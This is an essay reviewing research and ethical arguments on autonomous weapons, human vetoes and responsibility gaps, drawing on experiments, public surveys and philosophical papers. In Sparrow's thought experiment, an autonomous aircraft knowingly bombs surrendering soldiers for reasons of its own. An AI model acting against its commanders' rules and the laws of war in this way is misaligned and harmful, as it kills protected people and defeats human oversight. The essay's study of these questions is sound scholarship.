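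People judge machines more harshly when they read about an atrocity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow used a story to argue that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) adapted that story. In the adapted version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

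The 307 participants lived in the United States, Japan and Germany. They considered the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI, but they held the human more responsible, with effect sizes of 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The AI's average rating for moral responsibility was still above the midpoint of the seven-point scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from the midpoint in Japan.

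Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine than when he had sent a human pilot, with effect sizes between 0.58 and 0.73. Americans and Germans clearly held him responsible only when he had sent the machine, while the Japanese did so in both cases. The average of the pilot's and the general's ratings was about the same whether the pilot was human or machine, so some of the responsibility seems to have shifted from the pilot to the general. Even so, participants held a general who sent the machine less responsible than they held a human pilot.

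Kneer and Christen also write that people partly excuse superiors who work with an autonomous system rather than with another human, but their participants' ratings of the general show the opposite. They cite Feier and colleagues, who found that superiors escape punishment more easily when they delegate to machines than to people. The two findings are compatible, because Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment. For the same reason, their data are only indirect evidence for the "retribution gap" they discuss, in which people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves it.

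The drone experiment and the war-crime study agree that people hold a human more responsible than a machine in the same role. They differ in how much responsibility the machine gets. In the drone experiment it was 2.64, well below the midpoint of 4. Several differences between the studies might explain this:

- Participants in the drone experiment made the final choice themselves, while those in the war-crime study only read about someone else's.
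- Bringing down the drone was a defensible choice between bad options, and the rescue drone was there to save people. Bombing surrendering soldiers is a crime.
- The drone experiment also offered the programmer and the seller as people to hold responsible. The war-crime study offered only the pilot and the general.
- EMEX2 took "its own decisions", which may have led readers to imagine intentions behind the bombing.

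Neither study varied these features, so it is a guess which of them matters most.

Other research is just as mixed. According to Kneer and Christen's review, Malle and colleagues, Voiklis and colleagues, Stuart and Kneer, and Liu and Du all found that people blame machines as much as humans or more. Shank and DeSanti, who used real cases of AI breaking moral norms, found that people judged the AI less harshly. Some of the disagreement may come from the word "blame", which can refer to causing harm or to being morally at fault. People can blame faulty brakes for a crash without thinking the brakes acted immorally. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite work on bail decisions by Lima and colleagues, in which people gave an AI about as much blame and causal responsibility as a human but less moral responsibility. Kneer and Christen tried to prevent this confusion by asking about causal responsibility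 first, and their participants answered the two questions differently.

These ratings cannot show who is responsible, because that depends on what each person knew, could control and had a duty to check, and a majority can be wrong about it. Kneer and Christen themselves regard blaming the machine as a mistake. Kraaijeveld (2019) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that the desire to punish someone for harm done by a robot does not justify punishing anyone if there is no clear candidate for blame.

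The ratings still help predict how people will react. If people readily blame a machine described as making its own decisions, manufacturers and commanders have a reason to describe it that way, which Kneer and Christen call a serious threat. In the stadium case, a city might announce that the system "chose" the park, drawing attention away from whoever approved a system that could not recognise a garden party. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that an operator with little real say can instead become a scapegoat for the machine's proposals. But neither study measured how outsiders judge an operator who fails to use a veto, and the general in the war-crime story had no chance to intervene.

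### What the public will accept

Surveys ask which military tasks people would leave to a machine at all. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six uses of AI:

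| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying potential targets for air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units |

Support for military AI was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Autonomous killing had the least support in all nine countries. People who expected AI to benefit society were the most supportive of military AI, followed by those with hawkish views on foreign policy. Respondents who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions mainly opposed the autonomous lethal system rather than military AI in general.

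The survey's wording makes it hard to tell how much the human's role affected people's answers. The researchers labelled two uses "human in the loop", but neither question mentioned a human who decides. Only the question about destroying enemy units mentioned the human's role, in the words "without human intervention", and people may have reacted to that phrase. No question described a machine that acts while a human watches and can veto its actions, so the survey does not show what the public thinks of such machines.

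ARI, an American advocacy group, asked about control more directly in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a March survey of 2,200 US adults. Of those surveyed, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to" AI systems, and 73% supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can take a life. However, when ARI asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill someone, with no person having the final say, only 57% were opposed and 29% were in favour.

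Anyone who wants a human to approve every killing should also reject weapons that kill without a human decision. The difference between 73% and 57% is probably due to the wording, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure. ARI also did not specify what approval involves, so the poll does not show whether the public would be satisfied with approval like that of the stadium operator, who has 30 seconds and three head counts to approve the crash site.

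Questions about concern are even less informative. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that 54% of American adults were "very concerned" about AI weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. Between 53% and 56% were very concerned about each of the other five worries in the poll, which included misinformation and online tracking, so the poll may have measured little more than general unease about AI.

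Support for autonomous weapons also depends on the circumstances. In 2025, Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but 53% supported it if other nations developed them first. Horowitz had found a similar shift in an American experiment ten years earlier. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, reports that 41% in that experiment supported autonomous weapons described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support rose to 61% if the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives.

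The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected to this method in Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a blog post whose title alludes to the legal weight some people give to public opinion on weapons. Her own survey had found a majority against autonomous weapons. She thought Horowitz had primed his respondents by telling them to assume the weapons had advantages. Horowitz replied, in Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that if support had not risen even under that assumption, this would have been especially strong evidence of opposition. His experiment shows that many people's opposition depends on what they think the weapon will do, but it doesn't show how many would support a real weapon whose advantages were in dispute.

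Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that earlier experiments often used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval. The stadium case has the same problem because Tolmeijer and colleagues told participants that the drone belonged to terrorists.

*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) argues that the stability of people's attitudes depends on their moral conviction and on whether they care about a weapon's inherent characteristics or its outcomes. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish people who would never accept such a weapon from those who would accept a better one. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) have registered an experiment to measure how large an improvement people would require before they supported autonomous weapons or AI judges. For the stadium system, that would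 mean asking people how many lives it would have to save before they accepted it without an operator.

There is less evidence about the people who would have to use these weapons. In an American survey described by Good Authority, a political science site, service members and veterans opposed autonomous weapons even more than civilians did. Families of active-duty personnel were more supportive than the personnel were, perhaps because they were thinking of the risk to their relatives. ARI's 2026 sample included about 300 people from military households, but its topline report does not give their answers separately.

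## Ethical arguments for keeping humans in control

People can want a human to approve every killing without having a good reason for wanting this. Ethicists look for a principle that would justify the requirement. They then look for a counterexample, which is a case where the principle leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone can accept. If they find one, they have to narrow the principle, give it up or defend the conclusion.

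The principle that a human should approve every use of force is too broad. It implies that the defence system in the stadium case must wait for the operator, but also that a ship's gun must wait for approval to shoot down incoming missiles over open water, where the debris would hurt nobody, even if the crew has only two seconds to react. Waiting would probably kill the crew and protect no one. One could narrow the principle to force that may kill someone, then look for counterexamples to that version.

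### Who answers for what a weapon does

The best-known argument is about responsibility. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with Article 36's later policy paper, argues that nobody could fairly answer for an atrocity by a truly autonomous weapon. Other writers call this a responsibility gap. The argument has five premises:

1. It is wrong to fight with a kind of weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly answer for the people it kills.
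2. If an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, its programmers cannot fairly answer for it.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. Nobody else can.

It follows that using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow defends the principle in the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. He argues that if nobody has to answer for killing our enemies, we treat them like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them and why. His practical reason is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them. He accepts that wars involve accidental deaths for which no one is to blame. A weapon fails his test only if such deaths are typical of it, and he thinks anti-personnel mines fail.

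Sparrow describes an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, a case that Kneer and Christen adapted for their experiment. The aircraft knows that the soldiers have surrendered and kills them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Nobody can therefore explain the bombing as a mistake or a malfunction.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer takes on that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also do things its programmers neither predicted nor wanted. Sparrow compares blaming them for this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

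Sparrow thinks it is unfair to hold a commander responsible for the choices of a weapon that really selects its own targets, because the commander's order influences those choices without determining them. Blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine decides more. Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable. An officer who orders an artillery barrage, for example, is responsible for shells that land off target, because the officer accepted that risk.

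Sparrow thinks that holding a machine responsible makes sense only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. One could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but the victims' relatives would hardly see that as justice unless the robot could suffer in a way that moved us. Such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose of replacing soldiers with robots. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

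Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are not fully responsible for them. The comparison may weaken his argument, because most people would blame an officer who sent children into battle for what they did there, even if he couldn't control them. Sparrow could reply that the officer is guilty of using children but not of the murders they commit, a distinction on which much of the debate depends.

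### Accepting the risk and signing for it

One reply is that commanders are responsible because they decide where to use the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a version by Susanne Burri, who argues that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise when killing is permissible. A commander who uses it anywhere else is responsible for the unacceptable harm that results.

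Amoroso and Tamburrini object that commanders often can't know enough to make that judgement. They rely on a definition of control by Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that:

- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them

A commander may meet this definition when firing at a known bunker. It is much harder to meet with a weapon that searches a changing area for hours, because the situation may soon stop resembling the one the commander had in mind.

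Sparrow's objection seems weaker than it first appears. If a commander can't predict what a weapon will do in a crowded town and uses it there anyway, that is a reason to blame the commander. A responsibility gap remains only where the commander had good grounds for confidence and the weapon then did something nobody could have expected. Sparrow already tolerates such accidents with other weapons. He would have to show that they are typical of autonomous weapons, which depends on how those weapons perform.

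Another reply is that institutions can decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone agree to answer for whatever the machine does in exchange for a prestigious office, even if they have no other causal link to its actions. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* points to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among many people. This challenges Sparrow's assumption that only a programmer, a commander or a machine could be responsible.

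Someone who volunteers in advance to take the blame has less reason to complain of unfairness, and the victims' relatives have someone to turn to. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty. A man who promises to serve his brother's prison sentence has not committed his brother's crime. This arrangement provides compensation, an explanation and perhaps a resignation, but not deserved punishment.

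Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" for a weapon that will act too fast, or too slowly, for anyone to follow. The model is the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients decide how doctors should treat them once they can no longer choose. Commanders would first work with the system in trials and simulations, which would give them a chance to understand what they are signing. A fast cyber defence, for example, would run in slow motion so that they could go through each decision. Devitt leaves the legal details open and admits that it is uncertain whether such systems can be predictable enough.

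The responsibility argument therefore supports human control over the decision to use a weapon and the limits on its operation. It supports a veto on each attack only if nobody could otherwise be held responsible for that attack. Sparrow thinks that requiring human approval for every attack would avoid this gap in responsibility for now, but he expects militaries to drop the requirement because combat is fast and communication links are vulnerable. He thinks the gap also arises when a person makes the final decision but depends on a machine's information, such as when a pilot fires at an icon that software has marked as an enemy.

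The stadium operator depends on the system's figures in much the same way. The system compares crash sites by expected harm but does not detect who is at each site, a limitation its buyers could have discovered. This makes it very different from Sparrow's vengeful aircraft. By Sparrow's own reasoning, it is closer to artillery, so whoever approved it for use over a city is responsible. His argument is therefore a weaker objection to such a system than its reputation suggests.

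### Tracking and tracing

If a commander can be responsible for a weapon without touching it, what kind of control does the commander need? Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer an answer. They start from "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, people guide an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for machines:

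- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** someone can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must have a proper moral understanding of what the system does and of their own responsibility for it.

According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking depends mainly on whether a machine's behaviour changes when its controller's reasons change. One can therefore test it by altering a fact that ought to matter and checking whether the machine behaves differently. Engineers usually mean something else by control, namely the causal link between a controller and a machine, such as a steering wheel.

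If new data show another 50 people at a crash site, the stadium system will probably choose a different site, so it tracks the reason to endanger as few people as possible. But if the number stays the same and the adults are replaced with children from the kindergarten, the system's choice doesn't change, because it has no data on who the people are.

Whether that is a failure depends on which reasons are relevant. In Christen and colleagues' story, the park did have fewer people in it than the other sites. Someone who thinks every life counts equally could say that the system did what it should, even though the result was terrible, while someone who thinks children deserve special protection would say that it failed. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, a study of doctors' attitudes to decision support, points out that applying the tracking condition means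 first establishing whose moral reasons count, and which ones. The condition can't settle that dispute, but to apply it, designers have to take a side before the drone arrives.

### The person at the console and the distant commander

If the screen showed the garden party and the operator had time to react, the operator and the system together would track the reason to spare the children, which the software does not do alone. But an operator who sees only head counts and percentages has no more information about the people in the park than the software has, so adding a human veto does not make the decision more responsive to who those people are.

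The operator may fail the tracing condition too. They probably understand that people will die and that others may hold them responsible, but they may not know what the system ignores or why it favors the park. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that requiring an operator somewhere in the chain is too loose, since that person often has little information, little time and a display that steers the decision.

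By contrast, a commander who never sees the drone can meet both conditions, even with nobody at the console. In this example, she tested the system months earlier and learned that it only counts people. She therefore had the engineers exclude parks and schools during the day, restricted the system to match days and signed the order knowing that she would answer for any deaths. The system now responds to the reason to spare the children, and its choice can be traced to someone who understood it.

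Distance doesn't help by itself. If she had signed the order without reading the test results, she would fail as badly as the operator. Her control also lasts only as long as the situation she planned for. If the kindergarten moves its party to a car park, the exclusions no longer protect the children, and only better sensors or somebody watching that day could detect the change.

Several writers conclude that control is spread across decisions made by many people. Just Security describes it as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators throughout a system's life. Modern War Institute adds the campaign planner who brings a weapon into an area and authorises it to strike. This view is more realistic than one that focuses on the last person to press a button.

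The tracing condition, as worded above, also has a loophole. An engineer at the manufacturer might understand that the system can't recognise children and know that she shares responsibility for it, but have no power to stop the city from using it. The outcome would then trace back to a human with the right understanding, yet no one seems to be in control. The condition would work better if it required the same person to have both understanding and authority.

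Tracking and tracing are therefore reasons to require human control over design, testing and the limits on use. They are reasons to require a human veto only where the veto makes the system respond to something it would otherwise miss. Neither condition specifies how responsive the system must be, so two governments could accept both and still disagree about the stadium.

### The dignity argument

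Some people would still object even if the commander were responsible and the machine responsive. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought the debate should move from whether machines can select targets properly to whether they should do so at all. *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić, 2025) reviews his argument and the replies to it.

The argument starts from Kant's idea that every person's worth is independent of how they behave or what others think of them. To respect that worth, anyone who decides to kill must understand what taking a life means and be able to decide against it, for example out of mercy. Machines can do neither, so they should not make the decision. Heyns admitted that soldiers may lack compassion too, but thought a human at least might show it. Other supporters compare an autonomous weapon to a mousetrap, which kills whatever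 has certain characteristics and behaves in a certain way.

The dignity argument would still apply if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. At least in Heyns's version, it also covers combatants. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks only civilians can plausibly be said to suffer this kind of indignity, because soldiers know what to expect and can usually opt out, but that seems too optimistic about conscripts.

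A missile is an obvious counterexample, since it doesn't understand what it means to take a life either. Supporters can reply that a person, not the missile, chose the target and could have shown mercy, and that this person had the relevant understanding.

Mines are a harder case for the dignity argument, because whoever lays a mine does not choose the victim, and it kills anyone who steps on it. A supporter can accept that mines violate dignity too, and Sparrow does object to them because no one takes responsibility for who dies. But then the problem is not specific to AI, since artillery crews also shell areas without knowing who is there. Either much of ordinary warfare violates dignity, or a general intention to attack the enemy forces in an area is enough to respect it. If that intention is enough for an artillery crew, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for someone who launches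 an autonomous weapon at the same area.

Perišić reports a similar objection from opponents of a complete ban, who say that war violates dignity whoever does the killing. She thinks the objection has merit and that dignity is too vague to be the main justification for a ban. She also insists that a human should always be able to approve or reject a targeting decision.

The dignity argument probably does not support her conclusion. A soldier who looks at a man through a rifle sight can see that he is wounded and hold fire, but the stadium operator sees only "34 people" and "83%". If reducing people to data is disrespectful, having a human read the data and click "confirm" does not obviously correct that.

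Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make the related argument that nobody can write moral reasoning down as rules and that machines can't act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this argument and Sparrow's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. The missile example is useful here too, because a missile doesn't act for any reason, and we judge the person who fired it by that person's reasons.

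If the dignity argument is sound, it supports more control than any other argument here, though over fewer decisions. A human would have to decide on each attack that deliberately targets people, and know enough about them to be able to show mercy. The argument gives no reason to object to a machine that intercepts rockets. It is unclear whether it applies to the stadium case, where the people in the park are not targets but the system still selects them as the ones to endanger.

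### Different weapons, different levels of control

The arguments support different amounts of control over different decisions, so a single rule for all weapons is unlikely to fit them all. Amoroso and Tamburrini base their proposal on this point. They think a human has to catch the machine's failures, make sure someone is accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives.

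They reject the Dutch government's view that control during planning is enough. Their example is the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to attack. During that time, the enemy may move a radar next to a school. They also reject a ban on all autonomy, because it would outlaw defences such as Iron Dome, which hardly anyone objects to.

Instead, they want states to agree on rules that depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The strictest control would be the default, and states would have to agree on every exception:

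| Use of the weapon | Least the human must do |
|---|---|
| Any use without an agreed exception | Choose the target, alone or from a list |
| Attack on a target that planners chose beforehand | Approve it after checking that nothing relevant has changed |
| Attack on people where there are no civilians, such as the high seas or a desert | Approve the machine's choice |
| Purely defensive use against objects | Supervise, with the power to abort |

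Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as learning, swarming or long searches, are reasons to keep the default of human control. Weapons that need no human involvement after launch are ruled out unless their limits on time and space are so tight that the person who launches them has effectively chosen the target.

The British Brimstone missile shows how fine that last distinction can be. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has drawn. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that the missile chooses what to hit in this mode, even though the operator drew the box, so they would not make an exception for it. An earlier version, which had only an autonomous mode, did not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a change that let a human select the target by laser.

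The stadium system fits the defensive exception poorly, so the default should probably apply to it. The operator would choose a site from the list, and the system would not preselect one.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal is the most practical of these, and it is rightly cautious about people on the ground. But its levels describe the human's formal role, which may not match what the human contributes. They want a human to catch mistakes that people would easily notice, such as software mistaking a turtle for a rifle, but a person can do that only by looking at the turtle. Participants in the drone experiments could not look again, and many gave up correct answers. Amoroso and Tamburrini also require training and displays that people can understand, which may matter more than the choice of level.

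van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, also think that control comes in degrees. They add the competence of the available people to the factors that determine how much is needed. That seems a sensible correction, because a list of three crash sites is a different task for a trained officer than for a tired recruit.

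### Can a human inside the system control it?

A US Army programme called ATLAS shows the limits of giving humans a formal role. It aims to help crews of armoured vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can manually. The software lists "objects of interest" and a soldier picks one, which nominally meets Amoroso and Tamburrini's default. Schwarz uses ATLAS as an example of her concerns in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*.

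Schwarz thinks the operator of an AI weapon is part of a system of sensors, software and screens that determines what they see, which options they have and how long they may think. The system rewards speed, so the operator learns to act quickly. Most proposals for human control instead treat the weapon as a tool and the operator as someone outside it who uses it.

She describes three kinds of limits on human control. First, people who work with computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning when a moral decision needs slow deliberation. Second, they lack the knowledge to challenge the machine. An operator may know that a commander is prejudiced and question his order, but can't see the prejudice in a set of training data. Frequent software updates also make experience less useful, because they keep changing the system the operator has learned to understand. Third, the machine may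 act before anyone can intervene, and its predictions make decisions seem urgent even when there is time to wait.

Schwarz is "doubtful" that people under these conditions can keep the control that a moral decision requires. She still considers meaningful human control a useful legal concept, because it secures a minimum of human involvement and counters the idea that full autonomy is inevitable. She fears that soldiers who leave the hard part of killing to software will lose the ability to make moral decisions about it.

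Much of Schwarz's argument is a claim about psychology, and the experiments support it only in part. They show that unsure people defer to machines, but not that training, better information and more time could never help. The argument also applies more strongly to the operator than to the commander, who can take months to test a system. Software updates are a problem for the commander too, but she can order new tests after each one.

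If Schwarz is right, adding another approval step will achieve little. Her argument would instead support human control over earlier decisions, such as how fast a system may run and whether to buy one that leaves its operators no time to think. This is an inference, since she recommends no particular level of control.

Another way to keep humans in control is to make them faster. Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, considers plans for a pilot to fly alongside up to five armed drones and supervise them. The software might list targets so quickly that the pilot overlooks a civilian aircraft among them. Enemark argues that control is meaningful only if the pilot can override the drones in time, and asks whether a brain implant could make that possible. He concludes that an implant would do more harm than good, because it would put the pilot's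 protection after capture at risk and weaken the moral agency that human control was supposed to preserve.

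## Ethical arguments for less human control, and for machines that check humans

Armed forces could let their drones act without a pilot's approval instead of speeding up pilots with brain implants. The main moral argument for doing so is that if a machine harms fewer innocent people than a stressed human would, a human veto leads to more deaths.

### Robots that might behave better than soldiers

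The roboticist Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, does not expect robots to be perfectly ethical in battle, but he is convinced that they can behave better than soldiers. He gives six reasons:

- A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain.
- It may get better sensors than people have, such as radar that sees through walls.
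- It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement.
- It need not distort new information to fit earlier beliefs, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* may have done.
- It can combine more information from more sources before it fires.
- In a mixed team, it could monitor how everyone behaves and report violations.

Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office to show how much room there is for improvement. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had hit or kicked noncombatants or damaged Iraqi property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Very angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely as calm ones to mistreat noncombatants.

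Much of this supports using robots but not removing the human. A remotely controlled robot doesn't have to protect itself either, it can carry the same sensors, and its operator has less to fear. Arkin would probably reply that distance causes its own problems, because he thinks it lets people kill without feeling that they have killed anyone. Of his six reasons, speed is the most direct argument against waiting for a person's approval.

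The legal scholar Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls negative emotions. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can show that the weapon can obey IHL at least as well as human soldiers would there. He thinks weapons may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps only in decades, or never, in close urban combat.

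This version of the argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require robots to be better than humans in general. If a weapon passes the test, anyone who refuses to use it has to accept more civilian deaths for the sake of a principle. *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) adds that such weapons would reduce the psychological and moral risks to soldiers.

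### What a veto adds

Comparing a weapon with a soldier leaves out the option many people want, a machine whose choices a human can veto. A person who makes more mistakes than the machine can still improve its results if they veto some of its bad choices and almost none of its good ones.

Suppose a system chooses badly in 50 of 1,000 cases and its operator would stop 27 of those. If stopping a good choice leads to as many deaths as allowing a bad one, the operator helps only if they stop fewer than 27 of the 950 good choices, or under 3%. The Zurich students who knew that an AI was landing the spaceship expected crashes in 54% of the landings that failed and 38% of those that succeeded. At those rates, an operator would stop the same 27 bad choices, but also 361 good ones.

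Trained operators should do better than novices at a difficult game, but they would have to do so by a wide margin. They also need more restraint as the machine improves, because it makes fewer errors for them to catch and more good choices that they could wrongly override.

But some mistaken vetoes do more harm than others. If an operator wrongly stops a missile defence system, the missile hits. In the stadium case, a mistaken veto moves the crash to a worse site, so the harm it does is the difference in damage between the two sites. If an operator wrongly stops an air strike, a legitimate target survives, which may lead to deaths later, but there is often another chance to attack. The claim that vetoes lead to deaths is therefore most convincing for defences against rockets and missiles, which few people object to, and least convincing for planned attacks on people, which cause most of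 the controversy.

### Unfamiliar conditions and unmeasured errors

The outcomes argument also needs evidence that machines do better, but Arkin's reasons mostly describe what designers could build. He lists software that can tell combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems, and he admits it is too early to know whether the project will succeed. Heller thinks making this distinction is easier than critics suppose, because the law mostly relies on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands. But he accepts that some situations need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

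Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that developers often build and test autonomous systems on limited, artificial or unsuitable data. Bo, another of Heller's critics, adds that a system's accuracy on one dataset may be a poor guide to its performance in new situations, which are common in war. Heller replies that soldiers have the same problem, since no exercise can prepare them for everything or reproduce the fear of being killed. Heller also argues that a machine can train on more situations because it doesn't need to eat or sleep.

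In Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, Michael Santoro imagines troops who have heard of a threat involving a white van and now see one. He argues that if contextual cues, such as how the van moves, are regular enough to help a person judge whether it is dangerous, engineers can in principle build them into a model. This challenges the usual view that only a person can judge from context. If the situation is so new that the model fails, Santoro sees no reason to expect an operator with little time to do better.

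This argument overlooks that people and software can fail in different situations. An operator who has never trained for a garden party still knows what children look like and why they matter, while a system that only counts people will never detect that some of them are children. Every copy of a program also fails in the same situations, whereas soldiers' misjudgements vary more. Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator has no more information than the system, and one could respond by giving the operator more.

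Bo objects that without statistics on how often humans choose the wrong target, there is little to compare a machine's error rate with. Heller answers with psychological studies and figures on soldiers' shooting accuracy and on misidentified targets in Iraq and Afghanistan. These help, but a fair comparison needs error rates for people and machines in the same situation. Shooting accuracy measures whether a bullet hit the intended person, not whether that person was a legitimate target.

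Much of the evidence would come from the state that wants the weapon and the companies that profit from selling it. Heller insists that states must not leave the assessment to those companies, and in his earlier article he proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". A certificate means little unless someone other than the buyer can check the test results. The buyer and the checker also have to agree on what counts as an error, because a record that counts only deaths would list the park as a good choice.

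Even accurate error rates for each attack could give a misleading picture of war as a whole. Heller himself thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they reduce casualties and so make it easier for democracies to go to war. He adds that most weapons of the past century had the same effect. That may be true, but anyone who judges weapons by their outcomes still has to count the extra wars.

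Average performance is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because one refusal to launch a nuclear weapon could matter more than thousands of slightly better decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI leaves room for such human disobedience.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) raises a similar worry about mercy, suggesting that weapons that strictly follow the law could clash with its humanitarian spirit. One reason might be that the law permits killings that a merciful soldier would not carry out. Heller replies that stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good, but this claim also needs quantitative evidence.

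If the outcomes argument succeeds, it justifies removing the veto but not all human control. Santoro wants people to decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, because soldiers under pressure cannot do so consistently. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in its pattern of attacks, rather than second-guess each attack.

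Wood defends weapons that nobody can stop after launch by comparing them to a thermostat that learns to keep him comfortable. When he wears a thick sweater, it cools the office, even though a visiting colleague gets ill in the cold. In his view, the thermostat is still under his control, and he is the one who forgot his colleague. By the same reasoning, whoever set the system's limits without thinking of children would be at fault for the deaths in the park.

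### Supervisors who take the blame

Keeping a human in the loop so that someone is responsible can lead people to blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. But a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human, who had limited control over it.

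One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. A misleading reading made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Yet the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the plant's managers had ignored problems with clogged filters.

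Defenders of the outcomes argument can use this case too. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor without the human failures. The operators made the accident worse by overriding the automatic system, but they did so because of misleading instrument readings.

Elish thinks this is more than ordinary scapegoating, because the way organisations set up a system can direct blame at the operator without anyone intending it. For example, under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can count as having failed.

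Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and a newspaper headline blamed the computer. The technicians' only sign of the fault was that some patients felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Like the technicians, the stadium operator does not see what is wrong. But the children's deaths would be public at once, and Elish expects operators to be blamed most often right after a highly publicised accident.

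Christen and colleagues suggest that some might see the operator's blame as the "moral price" of better decisions by the human and machine together. That seems unfair, since the operator takes the blame for decisions that benefit others. Removing the operator's veto would spare them that blame, but so would showing them who is in the park, or holding the system's buyers responsible for what it could not detect.

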